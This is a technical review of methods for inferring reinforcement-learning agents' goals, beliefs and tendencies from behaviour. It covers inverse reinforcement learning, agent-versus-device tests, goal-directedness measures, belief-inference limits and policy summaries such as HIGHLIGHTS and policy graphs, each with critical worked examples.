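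Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions move the agent between states can identify any non-constant reward to any desired precision, apart from its units. The experimenter first finds the best state by repeatedly pairing off the candidates and letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to its partner, which halves the number of candidates each time. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best one, and seven rounds of gambles, run for all states at once, determine the rewards to within one per cent of their range.

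Real experimenters have less control, so in a second study Amin and Singh could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square gave the agent a reward of 10, five squares gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With behaviour from a single maze, the best of the estimates they tried was off by more than 5, on average, for the square it misjudged most. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

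### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards can also depend on moves, there is another ambiguity that no arrangement of walls removes. Suppose each square has a number Φ, and the agent gets an extra reward of 0.9 × Φ(new square) − Φ(old square) at each step. With a discount of 0.9, these extra rewards total −Φ(starting square) over an endless run, whatever the agent does, because the terms for later squares cancel. The best moves in every corridor are therefore the same whether the agent is rewarded for the coin alone or for the coin plus this kind of "progress". The terms would not cancel under a different discount. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch propose observing agents under two discount factors to resolve a related ambiguity, in agents whose training adds a bonus for varied actions. But the discount can't be changed in a finished policy, so an experimenter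 would have to train a second agent and assume that it had acquired the same goal.

An observer who guesses the discount wrong can also misjudge how much the agent values the mat. Suppose again that the agent walks to a coin seven steps away but prefers the mat when the coin is eight steps away. If the observer assumes a discount of 0.9, the mat appears to be worth about half a coin. If the agent actually behaves as though the discount were 0.8, the same two observations put the mat between 0.21 and 0.26 of a coin. Recording the agent's moves in these two corridors more precisely would not correct the error. A more drastic mistake is to infer the opposite of the agent's goal, which is possible because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that does as badly as possible on the opposite reward.

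Inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong because it assumes a wrong model of how the agent chooses actions, as well as because different rewards can explain the same behaviour (Arghal and colleagues, citing Skalse and Abate, 2023). Some methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that an agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Systematic faults are harder to handle. For example, if an agent never turns left because its training never required it to, it will seem to dislike whatever is on the left.

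Arghal and colleagues also note that Amin and Singh's result requires an agent that sees the whole state, always acts optimally, and generalises perfectly to each new environment. The last condition is hard for a trained network to meet. A maze that an experimenter builds to separate two rewards will almost necessarily differ from the mazes in which those rewards coincided, and training may not have determined what the network does there. The network may pursue one of the candidate goals or get stuck. It may also follow one goal in some new mazes and another in others, in which case no single reward explains its behaviour.

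### Agent or device

Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward that fits the motion of a falling stone. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a fixed rule does. They call a system a device when they describe it directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimises. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A mechanical description of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short.

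The comparison uses two averages, or mixtures. If τ is the observed trajectory, d a device and R a reward function, then

p_dev(τ) = Σ w_d × p(τ | d)

p_agt(τ) = Σ w_R × p(τ | R)

The weights in each sum add up to 1 and express how plausible each device or reward was beforehand. With equal prior odds on the two kinds of system, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Orseau and colleagues applied this calculation to a triangle that they could steer through a small grid containing four balloons. A device follows a rule that depends only on what is in the cell ahead and on the last move. An agent has one balloon as its goal and usually takes a best move towards it. The calculation averages over different levels of reliability with which the system might follow its rule or pursue its goal.

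Suppose the triangle moves right across open floor for ten steps, and each step is the only best move towards the red balloon. If an agent errs with probability ε, its probability of making ten correct moves is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. With four equally weighted goals, three of which fit too badly to matter, the walk has a probability of 1/44 under the agent mixture. The device meets the same situation ten times, and its probability of moving right every time, averaged over all its possible habits, is 1/286. The probability of an agent is therefore 0.87. This result depends heavily on which goals the observer was prepared to consider. If the list contained 400 goals, still with only one that fitted, the probability of an agent would drop to 0.06 for the same ten steps.

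Published results use negative log-likelihoods, where a figure of x stands for a probability of e⁻ˣ and a lower figure means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Source | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Orseau and colleagues | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.0001 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Orseau and colleagues | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Orseau and colleagues | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.9999 |
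| Moves at random | Orseau and colleagues | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | Langosco and colleagues | 30 | 14.1 | above 0.9999 |
| Loses its way from a new starting point | Langosco and colleagues | 69 | 72 | 0.05 |

Langosco and colleagues use the calculation to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture, on average, predicts its trajectories better than the device mixture does. For the policy that heads for the goal's old position, the odds that it is an agent are e^(30 − 14.1), or about eight million to one. For the policy that has lost its capability, they are e^(69 − 72), or about 0.05 to 1, a probability of 0.047. Langosco and colleagues report 0.0674, but the rounding of 72 and 69 would explain the difference.

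None of these trajectories came from a trained network. Langosco and colleagues scripted theirs, sending the "misgeneralising" policy along the shortest path to the old position and moving the "incapable" one at random until it reached a path it was supposed to have memorised. The test confirms that the formula separates clear cases of the two failures. To decide whether a real policy has a goal, researchers would need a list of rewards that includes something close to the right one. Langosco and colleagues admit that useful lists are hard to define and that the sums soon become too large to compute.

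The list of devices matters as much. The grid's devices do not receive their position as input, so they cannot express a rule such as "in this square, go up". A larger list would include such rules but give longer ones less weight. Orseau and colleagues consider a list of every computable device, with more weight on shorter programs. Because some of these programs plan towards a goal, the evidence for "agent" over "device" can never exceed a fixed limit, set by the length of a general planning program. To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computation time.

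Whether behaviour appears goal-directed can depend on how agents are modelled. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, models of agents with a single fixed goal predicted the route worse than models of devices did (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), which was evidence against the triangle having a goal. After Orseau and colleagues allowed the modelled agents to change goals occasionally, the agent figure fell to 30.30, and the same route became strong evidence for a sequence of goals.

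### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also build on the intentional stance, but use only chance as a baseline. They measure how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function (a score for outcomes that serves as a reward) than by guessing uniformly among the available actions.

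An agent can pursue a goal with more or less skill, so their measure considers every level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Statisticians measure randomness by entropy, hence the name maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In a problem where the agent sees the full state, these policies have a simple form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power β × Q. Here Q is a version of the action's Q-value that allows for the agent's later randomness, and β sets the skill. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. The measure is

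MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the policy's decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when policy π acts.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction also gives 0.8 to the correct side, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing uniformly gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows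 negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure can be changed by putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, so it avoids representational unidentifiability, but experimental unidentifiability remains. In the original corridor, the network that goes right and the network that compares the grids both score log 2 per step for "reach the coin". If the agent starts in the middle and the coin is equally often at either end, the network that compares the grids still scores log 2 on its first move, while the network that goes right moves towards the coin half the time and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the distribution in this way. They add that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one different move at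 the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. One test used a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The test extended the target from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. Its score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares, and the narrower goal of reaching only those squares fit its behaviour better than the true reward did.

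The class of utility functions must be restricted. If it includes functions that score the agent's own actions, every policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the maximum goal-directedness score, because one can say that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. One could likewise say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing outcome variables that exclude the actions, but the mathematics doesn't determine which outcomes an observer should choose.

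### Performance relative to capability

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a weak goal or a poor sense of smell. MEG treats the two alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

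Each R is an average return, and R_capable is the return of the best policy possible with the agent's capabilities. If random stacking produces a 15 cm tower, the agent builds a 17 cm tower, and its capabilities would allow 18 cm, the score is 2/3. An agent with limited capabilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. A score above 1 means that the experimenters underestimated the agent's capabilities.

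R_capable is the hardest quantity to estimate. Everitt and colleagues gave language models block-stacking tasks that divide into smaller ones. In the simplest, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two of the blocks, after measuring them as often as it liked with an unreliable ruler. To estimate R_capable for this task, they separately asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

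Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, did worse than their abilities, measured separately, would allow. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score depends partly on the model and not only on the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results only a little.

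A low score still has more than one explanation. Companies may have trained their models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively. Everitt and colleagues measure commitment to the goal in the prompt and make no claim about other goals. They also have to assume that the separate test brings out the model's full ability, because a model that made little effort in both the test and the task would get a high score. The method has another problem with a maze-solving network, which learned from whole mazes and may have no way to attempt one part of the task separately.

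### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard test these measures on awkward variants of the mouse example. In the first, the cheese is missing. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so a random walk is optimal, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. However, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0, because when all behaviour has the same utility, knowing that utility doesn't help predict the mouse's actions, and the best prediction is uniform. Rajcic and Søgaard know this but object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every mouse in it is as goal-directed as it could be.

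MEG measures an amount of evidence, and a grid without cheese supplies none. The objection would work if MEG were instead a percentage of the maximum. The real problem is that a hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also gets 0, though it surely has the goal of finding cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness, so an experimenter who wants the evidence has to put some cheese in the grid.

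The black hole collector is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whatever it does. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the mouse's moves can't affect its utility, and its goal-directedness score is again 0. But the mouse can take different routes to the hole, and Rajcic and Søgaard rightly argue that the answer depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. If the mouse always enters from the left, a utility function over its last square before the hole gives it the maximum score for the goal of entering from the left. The two scores are compatible because they are for different goals, so the mouse's goal-directedness can be measured only relative to a specified goal.

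Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-relative measure could handle such cases, because it compares the mouse with the best it is able to do. But if no action matters, the mouse, the capable policy and the random policy all have the same return, so the score is 0/0. Arguably the score should be undefined here, though MEG at least gives a number.

In their third case, which is harder, two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's move depends on the other's, so a diagram of what influences what contains a loop, and the standard causal models behind MEG do not allow loops. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may have anticipated this reasoning. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss using game-theoretic models to find an equilibrium, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its strategy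 alone. The computation needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the result holds only if both mice reason as the model assumes.

The loop comes partly from how the diagram is drawn. Each mouse can react to the other's move only after it is made, so if the diagram has a separate entry for each moment, its arrows run only forwards in time. An observer can also treat mouse B's policy as a fixed part of mouse A's surroundings and compute A's score as usual. This is adequate for a trained policy that plays against another frozen network. If B keeps learning, however, A's surroundings change whenever A's behaviour changes, and an earlier score may no longer describe A's current behaviour.

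### Limits on inferring beliefs

All of these methods take the agent's beliefs as given. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead take the agent's goal as given and ask what its behaviour in one environment reveals about its beliefs, and so about its choices in another.

Their assumptions make the observer's task easier. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, which is a set of rules that compute each variable from others and from hidden factors. The network need not contain this model in any recognisable form. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to the model. The model is also "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of the agent's decisions in the training environment. The observer can see those decisions, their consequences and the resulting utility.

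Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of its patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment A, and half of them do well on B. The hospital now wants to use the system for people who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

A may not be the better treatment, even though it looks like it, because the other 60 per cent of the training patients had a different blood pressure and nobody saw how they would have responded at this one. The hidden factors that gave them a different blood pressure may also affect how treatment works. If they would all do badly on A, its success rate under the new drug is 0.4, and if they would all do well, it is 1. For B, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. A system that believes the worst about A and the best about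 B prefers B by 0.4, while a system that believes the reverse prefers A by 0.8, and both would behave the same way in training. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete causal models that fit every observation but differ on which treatment is better.

In a case like this one, with two outcomes and no further information about the patient, their first theorem amounts to the following comparison. The lowest success rate that a grounded agent could expect from a treatment is

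P(patient does well and has the chosen blood pressure)

and the highest is that number plus

P(patient has a different blood pressure)

An observer can rule out one treatment if, and only if, the lowest possible rate for another is above the highest possible rate for the first. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had the chosen blood pressure, with the same results for each treatment, A's range would be 0.9 to 1 and B's 0.45 to 0.55. The observer could then be sure the system would not choose B. Predictions are safer when the new situation was common in training.

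Other theorems cover changes that the observer knows less about. Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments, including some where experimenters have already fixed part of what will change, can narrow the range of possibilities. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer has no idea what, the observer cannot rule anything out. Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. For example, an observer cannot tell from the system's decisions whether it believes that a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, with everything else about the patient's circumstances unchanged.

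Weaker assumptions widen the limits. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs about the training environment to be slightly wrong, the greatest possible preference for B rose from 0.4 to 0.55. When they assumed that the system was optimising its own closely related idea of health instead of the recorded one, it rose to 0.64. If the relation between the recorded utility and the one the system pursues is unknown, the limits are −1 and 1, and the behaviour gives no information about the preference. This last case matters for agents such as those in CoinRun because an observer who assumed that their goal was the coin would have started from the wrong utility.

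### Recovering a model from a policy

Jonathan Richens and colleagues published a theorem in 2025 that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It applies to agents that take a goal as part of their input and can reach a wide range of goals, including ones that require several steps in sequence. If such an agent fails rarely enough, its policy contains a model of its environment, which an observer can recover by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer sequences. The theorem does not extend to agents that can only pursue goals one step ahead.

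For example, suppose an agent is in a slippery corridor, where a step to the right succeeds with some probability that the observer wants to know. The observer gives the agent ten attempts to move right and a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then succeed more than k times, or press button B and then succeed at most k times. The observer repeats this with different values of k. If the true probability is 0.7, a competent agent presses A when k is 6, because more than six attempts succeed 65 per cent of the time. When k is 7 it presses B, because at most seven attempts succeed 62 per cent of the time. The observer can infer from this switch, without access to the agent's weights, that the agent treats seven as the median number of successes and so treats the probability as about 0.7.

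The two results are compatible because they are about different knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities with which the agent's own actions lead from one state to another in the environment where it is competent. Bellot and colleagues assume, under the name of grounding, that the observer already has that knowledge. The uncertainty in their result is about what happens when something outside the agent's control changes how the environment works. Both models of the medical system give the same predictions about what each treatment does to the original patients, so no bet about those patients could distinguish them. If the system could itself fix a patient's blood pressure, and could reliably reach goals that required this, bets about the results would reveal which model it acted on.

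The data also differ. If an agent accepts many goals, a researcher can run a new experiment with each instruction, while an observer who sees an agent pursue only one goal has to work with whatever choices it happens to make. "Contains a model" here means only that the environment's probabilities can be derived from the policy's responses. A huge lookup table with the same responses would contain a model in this sense, even though no entry in it would represent the corridor.

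The maze-solving network has no input for a goal. An observer can move the cheese or the walls, but cannot give the network a goal that tests whether it predicts a passage is open. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an observer can recover a model of the maze from the network's moves.

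## Summaries of what an agent tends to do

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour requires assumptions about its beliefs, its skill and how much it discounts future rewards. Describing what the agent usually does doesn't require most of these assumptions, but the full record of its behaviour is too long to watch. Two thousand games of Pacman would fill days of video, most of it showing Pacman eating pellets in passages with no ghosts. Researchers therefore summarise the behaviour by selecting clips, counting how often one situation leads to another, or fitting a simpler policy that acts like the original.

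### Choosing which moments to show

Sports scouts judge players from videos of selected moments, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, apply the same idea to agents. Their algorithm gives each state s an importance

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions available. For example, suppose an agent in a maze can step ahead, left or right, and has these Q-values in four states:

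| State | Ahead | Left | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor on the left | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.59 | 1.60 | 0.01 |
| Cheese ahead, door closing | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Open floor | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Floor collapsing on all sides | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The formula ranks the trapdoor first. It ranks the collapsing floor last because no choice makes much difference once the floor is collapsing. A summary limited to two clips would show the agent avoiding the trapdoor and reaching the cheese.

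Amir and Amir ran each Pacman agent for 50 games and kept the five most important states, showing each in a 40-step clip so that viewers could see what led up to the decision. If the most important states are all alike, the clips will be too. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new state is more important.

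In the experiment, people watched summaries of agents of differing ability and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the start of the first game, and the more varied clips helped further. This is good evidence that the clips help people compare agents' skill, but people can choose the better agent without knowing what either one is trying to do.

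Small changes to the formula change what viewers see. Pacman has nine actions, some of them redundant, and the agents often ignore the redundant ones and give them low Q-values. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measured the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. In the maze, this measure would move the trapdoor down to third place, because going ahead and going right are about equally good there.

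A more serious problem is that both formulas use the agent's own estimates. If the agent never encountered a trapdoor in training, its Q-value for stepping left might be 0.57 instead of −1.00. The state's importance would then be 0.03, lower than that of the open floor, and the summary would leave out the agent's most dangerous mistake. Comparing agents by their summaries is also difficult. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can have similar summaries if they act alike in the important states, even when one is much better overall. It proposes summarising the situations where their policies disagree.

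Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add several other criteria. Frequent states show the agent's routine, while rare states may show situations that it has learned to avoid or has hardly explored. Uncertain states are those in which its choices vary most. If pᵢ is the share of visits on which the agent took action i, and N is the number of actions, the variation is

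ξ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

An agent that takes each of four actions a quarter of the time scores 1 for how evenly it chooses among them. If it takes one action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, it scores 0.12. Sequeira and Gervasio also look for minima, which are states with a value no higher than that of any state that can follow, and maxima, which are states with a value no lower. Minima tend to show the agent in trouble, and maxima tend to show it doing well. Another kind of clip follows the agent's most likely route from a minimum to a maximum.

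Researchers can also choose clips for what viewers will infer from them. Sequeira and Gervasio describe work by Huang and colleagues, who modelled a viewer as doing inverse reinforcement learning and picked the examples most likely to lead that viewer to the robot's reward function. This can be a good way to teach people a goal the researcher already knows, but it is much less useful for discovering that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because the researcher has to know the agent's goal to choose the clips.

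### What viewers conclude from clips

To test how the choice of clips affects people's judgements, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents on a version of Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach a lilypad. The first agent had well-tuned vision and reached level 4.6 on average. The second reached only level 2, because it could see cars from much further away and became so cautious that it usually lost lives by running out of moves. The third received a penalty of 10,000 during training for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad, and never got past level 1.

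The study recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched clips of all three agents under six of eleven selection rules, and the instructions called the agents "players" so that viewers would take them for people. Viewers said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice. Sequeira and Gervasio then compared the answers with the agents' records, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. For the overcautious agent, the distances included these:

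| Clips shown | Where it spends time | Where it needs practice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima only | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Minima only | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Frequent states only | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Rare states only | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Frequent and rare states | 0.30 | 0.04 |

For this agent, clips from both ends of a scale gave viewers a more accurate impression than clips from one end. Showing one clip of every kind left viewers less confident than any other rule for choosing clips did, and led them to underestimate the agents.

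No selection rule scored well on the question of where the river-avoiding agent needed practice, with distances between 0.44 and 0.80, partly because of how the correct answers were defined. The answer key was based on the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it wouldn't jump onto the logs. Viewers who answered "the river" would have been marked wrong, even though Sequeira and Gervasio describe the river as the agent's main difficulty.

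Septon and colleagues asked people directly about agents' priorities, using a driving game with 127 participants and Pacman with 159. Each person saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states sampled at random. Half the groups also saw reward decomposition, which uses bars to split the agent's Q-values by type of reward. For each pair of rewards, such as those for driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

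The bars improved accuracy in both games, whereas HIGHLIGHTS clips on their own helped only in Pacman. The results for two of the harder comparisons show how little some people learned:

| What people saw | Speed ahead of lane changes | Blue ghosts ahead of ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
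| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Clips alone did no better than guessing on either question, and nothing tested did better than guessing on the question about ghosts.

The answer keys again complicate the results. In the driving game, the correct answers came from the rewards used in training, so a viewer who noticed that an agent had learned different priorities would have been marked wrong. In Pacman, the researchers decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars also display Q-values, so they gave viewers some of the evidence used to make the answer key. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. They also report that Huber and colleagues had earlier found little benefit from adding saliency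 maps, which mark the parts of the picture that influenced the agent, to HIGHLIGHTS clips.

People's impressions of how well they understood an agent did not reliably match their accuracy. In the driving game, the four groups were about equally confident and satisfied, although their accuracy differed. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar result for summaries of how teams of agents divide up their tasks. Its 20 participants each answered 12 questions, half after seeing summaries from a new method and half after seeing summaries from a baseline. They answered better with the new method but rated it higher only for completeness. A better test of understanding is to have people predict what the agent will do, as *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did before giving its participants a satisfaction survey.

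### Policy graphs and their measure of intention

Policy graphs record how often an agent does something, which a clip doesn't show. To build one, a researcher first describes each state by a short list of facts, called predicates, such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty". States with the same predicates become a single node. The researcher then counts, over many episodes, how often the agent takes each action at each node and how often each node comes next.

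Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, extend this method to goals. Their agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, collect it in a dish and serve it. A person proposes a desire, which is an action and the states in which the agent should take it, such as "interact" while holding soup at the serving hatch. An algorithm then uses the counts to calculate the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from each node. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this probability the agent's intention.

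Suppose an agent starts beside a finished pot of soup 100 times. It picks up the soup 80 times, reaches the hatch 60 times and serves the soup 54 times. In the other attempts, it wanders off and fails. At the hatch, its intention to serve is 54/60 = 0.9. While it is carrying the soup, its intention is 60/80 × 0.9 = 0.675, and beside the pot it is 80/100 × 0.675 = 0.54.

The user also sets a commitment threshold and ignores any intention below it. Interpretability is the share of time for which the agent has an intention above the threshold. Reliability is the average probability that it will fulfil the intention at those times. Suppose the 100 attempts contain 300 steps, of which the agent spends 100 beside the pot, 80 carrying soup, 60 at the hatch and 60 wandering. With a threshold of 0.5, interpretability is 240/300 = 80 per cent, and reliability is

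(100 × 0.54 + 80 × 0.675 + 60 × 0.9) / 240 = 0.675

Raising the threshold to 0.6 excludes the steps beside the pot. Interpretability then falls to 47 per cent, while reliability rises to 0.77.

The researchers built their graphs from 1,500 episodes per agent and proposed three kinds of desire: starting a pot, adding to one, and serving. A longer account, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), reports that with a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77 per cent of the time and a 91 per cent probability of fulfilling it. In a different kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15 per cent of the time. An agent that moved at random was also likely to fulfil its intentions, but had them less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the two measures need to be read together.

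Calling this probability an intention is questionable. If the coin is always on the right, both corridor networks reach it from every square. The desire to reach the coin would have an intention of 1 everywhere, with perfect interpretability and reliability, even for the network that contains only a constant. The desire to reach the right-hand wall would score just as well. The definition also has no deadline, so an agent that was bound to serve soup eventually would count as intending to serve it at every moment, even while fetching an onion. In practice, the algorithm drops routes whose probability falls below a cut-off, usually one in 10,000, which roughly limits how far ahead it looks.

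Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but defend it as useful. They can use their graphs to answer "why did you do that?" by finding a desire that the action made more likely to be fulfilled. In one case, an agent holding a dish in front of a finished pot had an intention of only 0.505 to serve the soup. The researchers explain that its partner often picks up a dish at such times and gets stuck holding it if there is no soup left, so the agent frequently lets the partner serve instead. The counts show that the agent often gives up serving in this situation, but they would be the same if the sight of the partner near the dishes simply triggered a different move.

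### Surrogate policies

A program can also use a policy graph to play the game. At each step, it finds the current node and picks an action at random, weighted by the counts. The graph then serves as a surrogate policy, a simpler policy that stands in for the original. Another common surrogate is a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation. To fit one, researchers record what the agent observes and does, and a standard algorithm finds the questions that best separate the observations by action. A person can read the resulting rules if the tree is small and its questions make sense. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that questions found automatically may rest on arbitrary thresholds, such as a cut-off between "high" and "low" sugar.

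Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the original policy. Researchers can measure it as the share of new observations on which the two policies choose the same action, or they can compare the policies' returns. These measures can disagree. In an example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a traffic light is green 5 per cent of the time, and an agent earns a reward only by going up on green. A surrogate that treats green like yellow could match the agent's action probabilities exactly on the other 95 per cent of steps and never earn a reward.

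Comparing returns would expose that surrogate, as well as one that lacks a memory the agent relies on. For example, an agent following Cassandra and colleagues' pattern of right, right, left reaches the goal in two steps on average. A policy graph that describes states only by whether the agent is at the goal would record that the agent goes right on five steps out of six. A surrogate that goes right at random with that probability needs about 3.4 steps.

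*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) goes further, arguing that if a surrogate performs as well as the agent, explanations based on it must capture the same processes. This doesn't follow. A decision tree fitted to either corridor network on the three training pictures would have no splits and always answer "right". It would perform as well as the network that compares the grids, but for a different reason.

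The Overcooked results also show that equal returns are weak evidence that a surrogate matches the agent. In a kitchen where each cook depended on the other, an agent and its human-like partner averaged 108 points. A surrogate for the agent scored zero when its predicates left out the partner. It scored almost the same as the original when they included the partner's position, and about nine points more than the original when they also included what the partner was holding. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that a surrogate that outperforms the agent may have captured a different policy.

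### The motives that observers supply

People also explain agents in terms of beliefs and goals without help from an algorithm. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first asked nine people to think aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They sorted the resulting statements into four main themes: the agent's goals (23 statements), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). In a second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of learning. The researchers extracted 1,105 statements from their 816 responses, and the same four themes were enough to organise them.

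Some of these statements attribute far more to the agent than it contains. One person said of the agent on the lake that "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto", because it had memorised them. The agent was a table of Q-values, in which a low value steers the agent away from a step but does not record that there is a hole. Another person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible. Hilpert and colleagues correctly note that the reward did not include this goal, but training still favours avoiding holes, because falling into one ends the game before the agent can earn its reward. This person probably described the agent's tendency correctly but misidentified its cause.

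The questions may have encouraged such answers. In the first study, the researchers asked what was going on in the "brain" of an agent that looked like an elf. In the second, they used robots to make the agents seem less human, but asked outright what goals and knowledge each robot had. The second study therefore shows that people can readily describe an agent in these terms, but is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted. Some participants still answered that a robot had no goals or knowledge. Statements that a robot lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last clips, when the robots were performing well. People seem to take competence itself as a sign of knowledge, so they would probably credit a lookup table with as much knowledge as a planner that made the same moves.

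### Stating a tendency with its conditions

A good summary can establish a tendency and the conditions under which it holds, but only if we know how the researchers chose the episodes. If an agent does something in 1 per cent of episodes, five episodes picked at random have a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. HIGHLIGHTS may find the behaviour in far fewer clips if the agent's Q-values mark those moments as important. But viewers can't tell from the clips how common the behaviour is, because the algorithm picked them for being unusual.

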